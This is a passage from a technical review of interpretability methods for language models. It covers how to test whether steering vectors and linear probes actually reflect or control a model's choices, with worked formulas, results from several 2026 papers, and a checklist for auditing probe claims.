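| Llama-2-7B, truthfulness | +0.30 | +0.17 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, latent steering had 1 to 5% of the effect of steering written reasoning. Huang and Qi describe the changes as normal-sized, but a change of 13 standard deviations is far outside ordinary variation. The largest changes in Llama-2-7B, 1.3 and 1.6 standard deviations, are closer to normal. In that model, latent steering had 5% of the effect of steering written reasoning on politics but more than half on truthfulness, so the gap between the two methods is less consistent than it appears in Llama-3.1-8B.

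Huang and Qi propose that changes made during latent reasoning transfer poorly when the model starts writing. Their experiment leaves room for other explanations, because the latent and written versions have different weights, and because measuring the outcome as a difference in probabilities could have missed a shift in the log-odds.

They also tested whether reversing the vector reverses its effect. Let $\Delta m^+$ and $\Delta m^-$ be the changes in margin at strengths $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$. Each pair of changes has two parts:

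$$\text{reversing} = \frac{\Delta m^+ - \Delta m^-}{2}, \qquad \text{non-reversing} = \frac{\Delta m^+ + \Delta m^-}{2}.$$

If adding the vector changes the margin by +0.6 and subtracting it changes the margin by −0.5, the reversing part is half the difference, 0.55, and the vector controls the margin. If the changes are +0.6 and +0.5, the reversing part is only 0.05. Adding and subtracting the vector then both favour the same option, which would look like control if only addition were tested.

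Huang and Qi compute a score by dividing the reversing part by the steering strength and taking the absolute value. This score was 27 to 70 times smaller for latent reasoning than for written reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B, and 9 to 14 times smaller in Llama-2-7B.

The sign matters too, as the pleasure vector's effects at different layers show. The last two columns come from applying the formulas above to the margins in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*:

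| Layer | Change at +200 | Change at −200 | Reversing part | Non-reversing part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.13 | −1.50 | +0.81 | −0.69 |
| 13 | −0.69 | +0.56 | −0.63 | −0.06 |
| 14 | +1.19 | −1.03 | +1.11 | +0.08 |
| 15 | +0.94 | −1.56 | +1.25 | −0.31 |

At layer 14, nearly all of the effect reverses. At layer 10, almost half of it does not, so part of the effect there may be a general response to disturbance. Steering does control the preference at layer 13, but adding the pleasure vector lowers the preference for the option associated with pleasure instead of raising it.

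### Better discrimination or more "yes" everywhere

Steering can raise the number of correct "yes" answers just by making "yes" more likely on every question. Signal-detection theory separates this from a better ability to tell the questions apart. Let $H$ be the hit rate, the share of questions calling for "yes" that get it, and let $F$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of the others that also get "yes". Then

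$$\text{sensitivity} = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \text{criterion} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion to the matching point on a standard normal distribution. A high criterion means reluctance to say "yes". With equal numbers of both kinds of question, for example:

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 | 70% |
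| "Yes" more likely everywhere | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 70% |
| Better discrimination | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |

Someone who counted only hits would see the same improvement in the last two rows.

The linear prediction implies the second row. If steering adds the same amount to every margin, the items stay in the same order, so no amount of steering can separate them better. To improve discrimination, the vector has to affect questions whose correct answer is "yes" differently from the others.

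In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on decisions about whether to act. They trained a probe to predict a model's own "yes" and "no" answers to questions about whether it is wise to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a dry room. They then used the probe's direction as the steering vector on When2Call, a benchmark in which the model should call a software tool in some cases but not others.

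| Model | Tool calls before | After | Criterion before | After | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 60% | −0.18 | −0.32 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 50% | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24% | 29% | +0.78 | +0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 37% | 55% | +0.39 | −0.13 | −3.2 |
| Phi-4 | 57% | 59% | −0.30 | −0.33 | −3.8 |

Steering made all five models more likely to act, but none became much more accurate. This table can't show that sensitivity stayed the same, because the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept sensitivity within 25% of its original value.

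Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which they trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they scored. AUROC changed by less than 0.02 on the five benchmarks where they could compute it from the answers' log-probabilities. Accuracy generally rose where a model had been too reluctant to act, and mostly fell or barely changed where it had been too ready to act.

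Much of the shift was a preference for the word "yes". When the researchers asked "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" favoured using the tool, most of the shift on their own questions changed sign. In a related test, they used fifty labelled examples per benchmark to choose the sign and strength of steering. Adding a constant to the answer token's logit, with the constant chosen the same way, did as well as steering in 19 of 20 cases. If an experimenter can match a steering result by adding a constant to one logit, they have little reason to conclude that the vector changed the model's judgement.

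Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised sensitivity in all four models and improved their accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind by 17 to 24 points.

### Checks on a steering result

Every dose curve should include both adding and subtracting the vector, and the part of the effect that reverses with the sign should be reported separately from the part that doesn't. Steering needs random vectors of the same size as controls, just as patching does, but vectors for other tasks are a harder comparison, as the Qwen results show. Of 16 models that Dong and colleagues steered, 11 moved significantly towards acting. Only four also passed two controls: a comparison with random and perpendicular vectors, and a test that removed directions linked to refusal, sycophancy and engagement.

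Measuring the effect on held-out examples matters when choosing the strength as well as the layer. The small shift in the table for Phi-4 disappeared when Dong and colleagues chose the strength on half of the examples and measured the effect on the other half.

The natural scale of the state tells a reader how extreme an edit is. For matched prompts, a simple measure is

$$\text{relative size} = \frac{\|\alpha v\|}{\text{median of } \|h_{+,i} - h_{-,i}\|},$$

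taken at the layer and position of the edit. A value near 1 means that the edit is as large as a typical natural difference, while Shih and colleagues' vectors had values of 77 and 26. The dose curve should include strengths near 1 even if their effects are small, because those effects are the most relevant to ordinary prompts. A natural-sized edit can still point in an unnatural direction, so patching the real state at the same place is a useful comparison.

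Damage to unrelated answers needs its own measurement. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the actual next token in ordinary text. For a perfectly trained simplified model, they prove that a small strength raises it by

$$\Delta\text{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}C\alpha^2,$$

where $C$ measures how unevenly the vector changes the tokens' logits. There is no term in $\alpha$ alone because a perfectly trained model is already at the lowest possible loss, so a small step in either direction can't improve it. Doubling the strength therefore doubles the effect on a linear margin but quadruples the damage. Real models showed the same U-shaped curve near zero when tested on a million tokens of web text, and the damage levelled off at large strengths.

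In a forced-choice experiment, it makes sense to include unrelated questions and report how often their answers flip, and their accuracy, at each steering strength. If steering towards "yes" on tool questions also adds 2 nats to "yes" on geography questions, the vector is probably acting on the answer word. The total probability of the answer options also needs checking at each strength.

### Why a moved answer doesn't explain the original choice

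When steering changes the answer, it shows that the edited state can affect the answer through some path, but not that the model used that path to choose its original answer. For example, adding enough of the readout direction at the last layer can flip any choice, whatever computation produced it.

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the model quickly turns their function vector into a lasting representation of the task. If it does, the vector's effect should survive when they subtract the vector a few layers later. For all 14 vectors they tested, across two models and four tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until late in the network to subtract the vector, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

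The vector might instead represent "the correct answer". One test of this gave the answers arbitrary labels and swapped which label was correct. Without steering, Qwen followed the new labelling on 93.3% of pairs and Llama on 70.3%. The steering effect did not follow the new labelling. Part of it favoured whichever label was wrong, by 0.32 nats in Qwen and 0.25 in Llama, and another part favoured the same label regardless of which was correct.

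In a separate experiment, they found an edit that the model does use as information. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the current state after each one. Part of that state is a bit, 0 or 1, that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the hidden state at the token for this bit so that it represented the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged. The next move then determines what the model should write if it uses the edited value.

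When the old and new values led to different results, the model's next bit matched the edited value 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another. With control edits, it matched about 2% of the time. When the edit stayed the same but the next move changed, the result changed accordingly. An edit that only pushed the model towards one answer would not do this, so the model must have computed its next step from the edited value.

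A function vector also changed the next bit as intended on 64.3% of held-out examples under the first set of rules, slightly less often than the edit Shih and colleagues had made using 16 directions. At most 13.4% of the function vector's squared length lay in those directions, so the two edits produced similar answers through largely different changes to the hidden state.

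## When a readable internal signal does and does not match the answer

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's hidden states. If a probe can extract a piece of information from those states, they contain that information, but the model may still not use it when choosing an answer.

The most common kind of probe, a linear probe, computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ from the hidden state $h$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is the model's margin for A over B. The second is positive when A is correct and negative when B is correct, but later layers ignore it. If the state is (1, −1), the model answers A, while a probe with weights (0, 1) and $b = 0$ correctly indicates B. Changing the second coordinate to +1 would switch the probe's prediction to A without changing the margin or the model's answer. If the two coordinates have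 the same sign on most questions, the probe will also predict the model's answers well, even though the coordinate it reads has no effect on them.

### The knowledge-prediction gap

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) measures how often a probe and the model disagree. Park and colleagues trained two probes on the last-token states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will give. The prediction probe was often more than 90% accurate, and the knowledge probe was often more accurate than the model. The last two columns of the table describe the paper's proposed correction.

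| Model and questions | Model's accuracy | Knowledge probe's accuracy | Probe and model disagree | Accuracy after correction | Share of accuracy gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 76.3% | 37.9% | 73.5% | 86% |
| Llama, BBQ-Age | 59.9% | 89.1% | 40.8% | 76.8% | 58% |
| Llama, BBQ-Religion | 67.6% | 78.1% | 20.9% | 68.8% | 11% |
| Llama, GSM8k | 32.6% | 36.6% | 46.3% | 36.6% | 100% |
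| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 80.1% | 38.2% | 64.1% | 25% |
| Qwen, BBQ-Age | 83.2% | 92.5% | 16.0% | 85.5% | 25% |
| Qwen, GSM8k | 47.8% | 50.3% | 39.7% | 49.2% | 56% |

TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and GSM8k contains arithmetic word problems. The accuracy gap between the probe and the model nearly disappeared on science exams. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, the probe was at most 0.2 points more accurate than the model, and the two disagreed on 1.5 to 10.3% of questions.

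Frequent disagreement isn't always a sign of unused knowledge. On GSM8k, Llama and its probe gave different answers to almost half the questions, but neither was much more accurate than guessing, which would get 25% right. So most of those disagreements must be between two unreliable answers.

The larger gaps on BBQ could have more than one explanation. The correct answer to about half of its questions is "undetermined", which Llama chose in 13 to 27% of cases and the probe in 38 to 51%. Park and colleagues suggest that a preference for definite answers overrides the model's knowledge. The gap may also arise because the probe was trained on the benchmark's correct answers, so it could learn how often to abstain, an opportunity the model did not have. Probes trained on one benchmark also gave limited help on most others, which would be expected if they had partly learned patterns specific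 to that benchmark.

### The angle between the probes

Each probe has one weight vector per option, and together these vectors span a subspace. Principal angles compare two subspaces by pairing their directions as closely as possible. At 0° the subspaces coincide, and at 90° they are perpendicular. The average angle between the knowledge and prediction subspaces was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and almost 90° in the late layers. For comparison, random subspaces give 88.7°. Across eight benchmarks, the angle was larger where the probe and the model disagreed more. The rank correlation was 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen, though the Qwen result could be chance ($p = 0.106$).

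Two probes can be separated by a wide angle and still give the same answers. For example, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but they agree on every question if each state's two coordinates are equal. The actual signals overlap. When Park and colleagues projected the states onto the two subspaces, they found a CKA of 0.4 to 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. How often the probes disagree is therefore easier to interpret than the angle between them.

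### Closing the gap

The proposed correction, KAPPA, makes the smallest edit to the hidden state that sets the prediction probe's scores equal to the knowledge probe's. With a single score per probe instead of one per option, and $s$ for the scores, it is

$$h' = h + \frac{s_{\text{know}} - s_{\text{pred}}}{\|w_{\text{pred}}\|^2}\,w_{\text{pred}}.$$

In the opening example, the prediction probe has weights (1, 0) and a score of 1, while the knowledge probe's score is −1. The edit changes the state from (1, −1) to (−1, −1), and the model now answers B.

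The table shows the results of editing six layers, which closed most of the accuracy gap on TruthfulQA in Llama but only a quarter of it in Qwen. In the larger Qwen3-14B, editing six layers closed 43% of a 14-point gap on TruthfulQA. On BBQ-Religion, editing three layers instead of six raised Llama's accuracy to 76.5%, closing 85% of the gap instead of 11%.

The correction reads the hidden state with a probe trained on correct answers, then writes the result into a direction that controls the output. The gains are good evidence that this prediction direction affects the choice. They are weaker evidence that the model's hidden state contained a correct answer that it didn't use, because writing in correct answers from any other source should also raise accuracy.

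### Correctness or the model's own judgement

Even a probe trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones may instead detect whether the model endorses an answer. Such a probe can still score well, because a model usually endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on answers where correctness and endorsement conflict.

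Four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times. Lu kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers, took one right and one wrong answer to each, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of the answer, before this follow-up question. The informative cases are right answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed.

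Lu also derives when a probe will follow the judgement. Let correctness add $a$ to the state of a right answer and subtract it from that of a wrong one, and let endorsement do the same with $e$. A probe fitted to cases where the two agree has the direction $2(a + e)$. A wrong, endorsed answer differs from a right, rejected one by $2(e - a)$, so their scores differ by

$$2(e-a)\cdot 2(a+e) = 4\left(\|e\|^2 - \|a\|^2\right).$$

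If $e$ has length 3 and $a$ has length 1, the difference is +32, and the probe ranks the wrong answer higher.

A direction computed from right and wrong answers can track the model's judgement rather than correctness. Lu subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones, without using the model's judgements, and tested the resulting direction on another subject. In all eight tests, which used mathematics and film questions, the direction tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers the model rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. A probe that tracked correctness would score below 0.5.

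Separate directions for judgement and correctness gave a clearer contrast. The judgement direction predicted the model's judgements on the other subject with an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.167 to 0.441, which is worse than guessing. This can happen if the two directions overlap and the judgement part is larger. The difference between the two directions' scores remained in all eight tests after Lu adjusted for the answer's log-probability and length. It also remained in 15 of 16 cases on MMLU and TruthfulQA after adjustment for the answer letter.

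The tests cover selected questions with confident judgements, so they don't show how often an ordinary correctness probe fails. They also don't involve editing hidden states. Park and colleagues' knowledge probe is more accurate than the model's choice, so it can't reflect only that choice, but it could still partly reflect the model's opinion.

### Task preferences

In other cases the internal signal and the choice are correlated. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, with tasks drawn from a pool of 6,000. From these choices they computed a preference score for each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict that score from the hidden state at the end of a prompt containing only that task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at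 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

The probe's scores also changed along with the model's preferences. Adding an instruction such as "you adore cheese" shifted both the probe's scores and the model's choices on related tasks, and the two shifts correlated at about 0.95. A stricter test used matched harmful and harmless tasks. With no persona, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks an average of 4.52 lower than harmless ones, but with an evil persona it scored them 1.15 higher. The same kind of probe trained on a separate text-embedding model scored harmful tasks lower in both conditions (by 3.23 and 1.01), so the text alone probably doesn't explain the reversal.

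Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction influences Gemma's choice between two tasks. At layer 23, they added the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, using 150 pairs in both orders. With an edit of 6% of the hidden state's average length, Gemma chose the task with the added direction about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs lowered its rate of choosing that same task to about 1%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They picked the range of strengths to display after seeing the results, though a swing this large is unlikely to depend on that choice.

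The probe generalised best at layer 32, whereas steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. Several perpendicular probes also predicted preferences on familiar tasks, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the angle between two probes.

The probe was more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering along it had no comparable effect in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, may respond differently to such edits. Alternatively, the probe may detect a by-product of the preference that the model doesn't use. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, so the causal claim holds only for Gemma.

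### Choosing between two documents

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, found a similar contrast in much smaller models. They gave Qwen3.5-0.8B a question and two documents with incompatible answers. The model often answered from one document without mentioning the conflict. Subtracting the average hidden state for one choice from the average for the other gave a direction that separated the two choices on new questions with an AUROC of 0.99. The direction still tracked the chosen document when the documents swapped places, so it doesn't simply encode position.

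That figure comes from hidden states at the tokens where the model writes its answer. Probes at the end of the prompt were much weaker. The signal may therefore partly reflect an answer the model is already writing, so it is weak evidence that the model had chosen its answer earlier.

Steering shows that the direction can affect the choice. Without steering, Qwen answered from the second document in 51.5% of 200 trials. Adding the direction raised this share to 74.7% of the trials with a clear choice, and subtracting it lowered the share to 32.2%. Random directions left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. In Gemma 3 1B, the choice was almost as readable (0.98), but steering changed only 28 of 960 answers, 27 of them as predicted, while random edits changed two. The edits covered different tokens in the two models, which may explain part of the difference in steering's effect.

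Reading the model's choice of source doesn't reveal whether it will tell the user that the sources disagree. Even when the prompt asked Qwen to point out any disagreement, it did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 replies. The direction that best predicted whether it would was in a later layer, before the reply began, and had an AUROC of 0.77. Assefa and Cho steered Qwen along this direction on 109 prompts where it had failed to mention the conflict. The steering made it do so in up to 29 cases, and adding a second direction raised the number to 46.

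### Directions that change with the persona

A direction in hidden-state space can relate differently to the answer when the prompt changes. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) built 33 directions in Llama 3.1 8B from pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or soft and hard. They built each one separately under prompts that told the model to respond as a liberal or as a conservative. With no persona, the liberal–conservative direction was almost unrelated to the good–bad one. Under the liberal persona, "liberal" aligned with "good" (cosine 0.39), and under the conservative persona, "conservative" aligned with "good" (cosine 0.47).

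They then steered along one direction and measured the margin on a different pair of words. For example, they tested whether steering towards "soft" makes the model more likely to rate a word "good". If the geometry matters, closely aligned directions should have larger side effects on each other.

| Source of the alignments | Correlation with side effects, liberal persona | Correlation with side effects, conservative persona |
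|---|---|---|
| Same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Alignments from the same persona predicted the side effects best. Differences between the personas' alignments also predicted differences between their side effects, with a correlation of 0.69 over 1,056 ordered pairs of directions. This is good evidence that the changed geometry is relevant to the margin. But a correlation of 0.59 explains only about a third of the variance, and the assistant's geometry predicted the liberal persona's side effects nearly as well as that persona's own geometry did.

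The readings of truth probes can change in the same way. Kozlowski and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on uncontroversial statements with no persona, and all were 94 to 99% accurate on new ones. They then applied the probes to controversial claims. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, one probe's median probability of truth was 86% with no persona and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median was well below 50% for all three probes. The truth of the claims hadn't changed, so the probes were at least partly measuring the viewpoint the model had adopted. This fits Lu's finding about endorsement, and it means that a probe's high accuracy on easy statements doesn't guarantee that its readings will mean the same thing elsewhere.

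### Bias after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change what each coordinate of a hidden state represents, so subtracting one model's hidden states from another's can be misleading. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing each sentence, in both models, through its cosine similarities to the same 1,000 sentences.

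For sentences about a social group, let $\bar d_-$ be their average distance from negative statements, such as "This person is unreliable", and $\bar d_+$ their average distance from positive ones. The bias shift is

$$\Delta B = (\bar d_- - \bar d_+)_{\text{after}} - (\bar d_- - \bar d_+)_{\text{before}}.$$

If the distances are 0.8 and 0.6 before fine-tuning and both 0.7 afterwards, the shift is −0.2, so the group has moved towards the negative statements.

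They fine-tuned each of three models separately on harmless and harmful data, then blended the two versions in different proportions. The table gives the correlation between $\Delta B$ and the change in biased or toxic output. Negative values are in the expected direction. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

| Output test | Mistral, full | Llama, full | Gemma, full | Mistral, LoRA | Llama, LoRA | Gemma, LoRA |
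|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | −0.67 | −0.68 | −0.37 | −0.61 | −0.65 | −0.04 |
| DecodingTrust | −0.82 | −0.84 | −0.34 | −0.77 | −0.75 | −0.14 |
| ToxiGen | −0.19 | −0.62 | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

The correlation was statistically significant in 15 of the 18 settings. The exceptions were Mistral on ToxiGen after full fine-tuning and Gemma on the first two tests after LoRA. $\Delta B$, which accounts for the direction of change, was also better at detecting which versions of Llama had become more biased on WildGuardMix than a CKA-based measure of how much the states had changed in any direction (AUROC 0.964 versus 0.864).

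The design probably makes the two measures correlate more strongly than they would elsewhere. Each setting has only seven versions of a model, which differ mainly in their share of harmful training, and that share can affect the hidden states and the outputs separately. Each social group is also treated as a separate observation in the correlations, although the results for all groups in one version come from the same weights. Jeliński and colleagues leave open whether the relation is causal and whether it holds for ordinary fine-tuning.

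### Auditing a probe claim

Missing controls can make a probe look far better than it is. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) initially reported that a linear probe picked the human-preferred reply 84.5% of the time. Adding the missing controls lowered this to about 61%, where guessing gives 50%. The checks below start with those that need no further access to the model.

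1. **Control for the options' log-probabilities.** A probe for the model's choice may only repeat the decision margin, so check, as for predictors of flips, whether adding it improves on the margin alone. For a correctness probe, fit

$$\text{probe score} = c_0 + c_1 \times \text{log-probability} + c_2 \times \text{length} + \text{remainder},$$

and test whether the remainder still separates right answers from wrong ones.

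2. **Control for the answer letter.** Reassign the letters and apply the same probe, as Wong and colleagues did. If its reading follows the letter, it doesn't identify the content.

3. **Use cases where the explanations conflict.** To claim that a probe reads correctness, test it on wrong answers that the model endorses and right ones that it rejects. Report these separately, because a few conflicts barely affect the overall accuracy.

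4. **Compare with simpler classifiers.** Train one on text embeddings from another model, and one on the same hidden states with shuffled labels. The first shows how much the wording alone predicts, and the second whether the procedure finds patterns in noise.

5. **Test new templates with the probe frozen.** Change the wording, the option order, the persona and the dataset. Refitting the probe for each condition would show that the information is still readable, but not that the same direction carries it.

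6. **Intervene.** Steer along the probe's direction, with the usual controls, at several layers, including layers before the one where it reads best. Then remove the natural variation along the direction by setting the probe's score to its average on every prompt. If steering moves the margin but this removal doesn't, the model may not rely on the direction in ordinary use.
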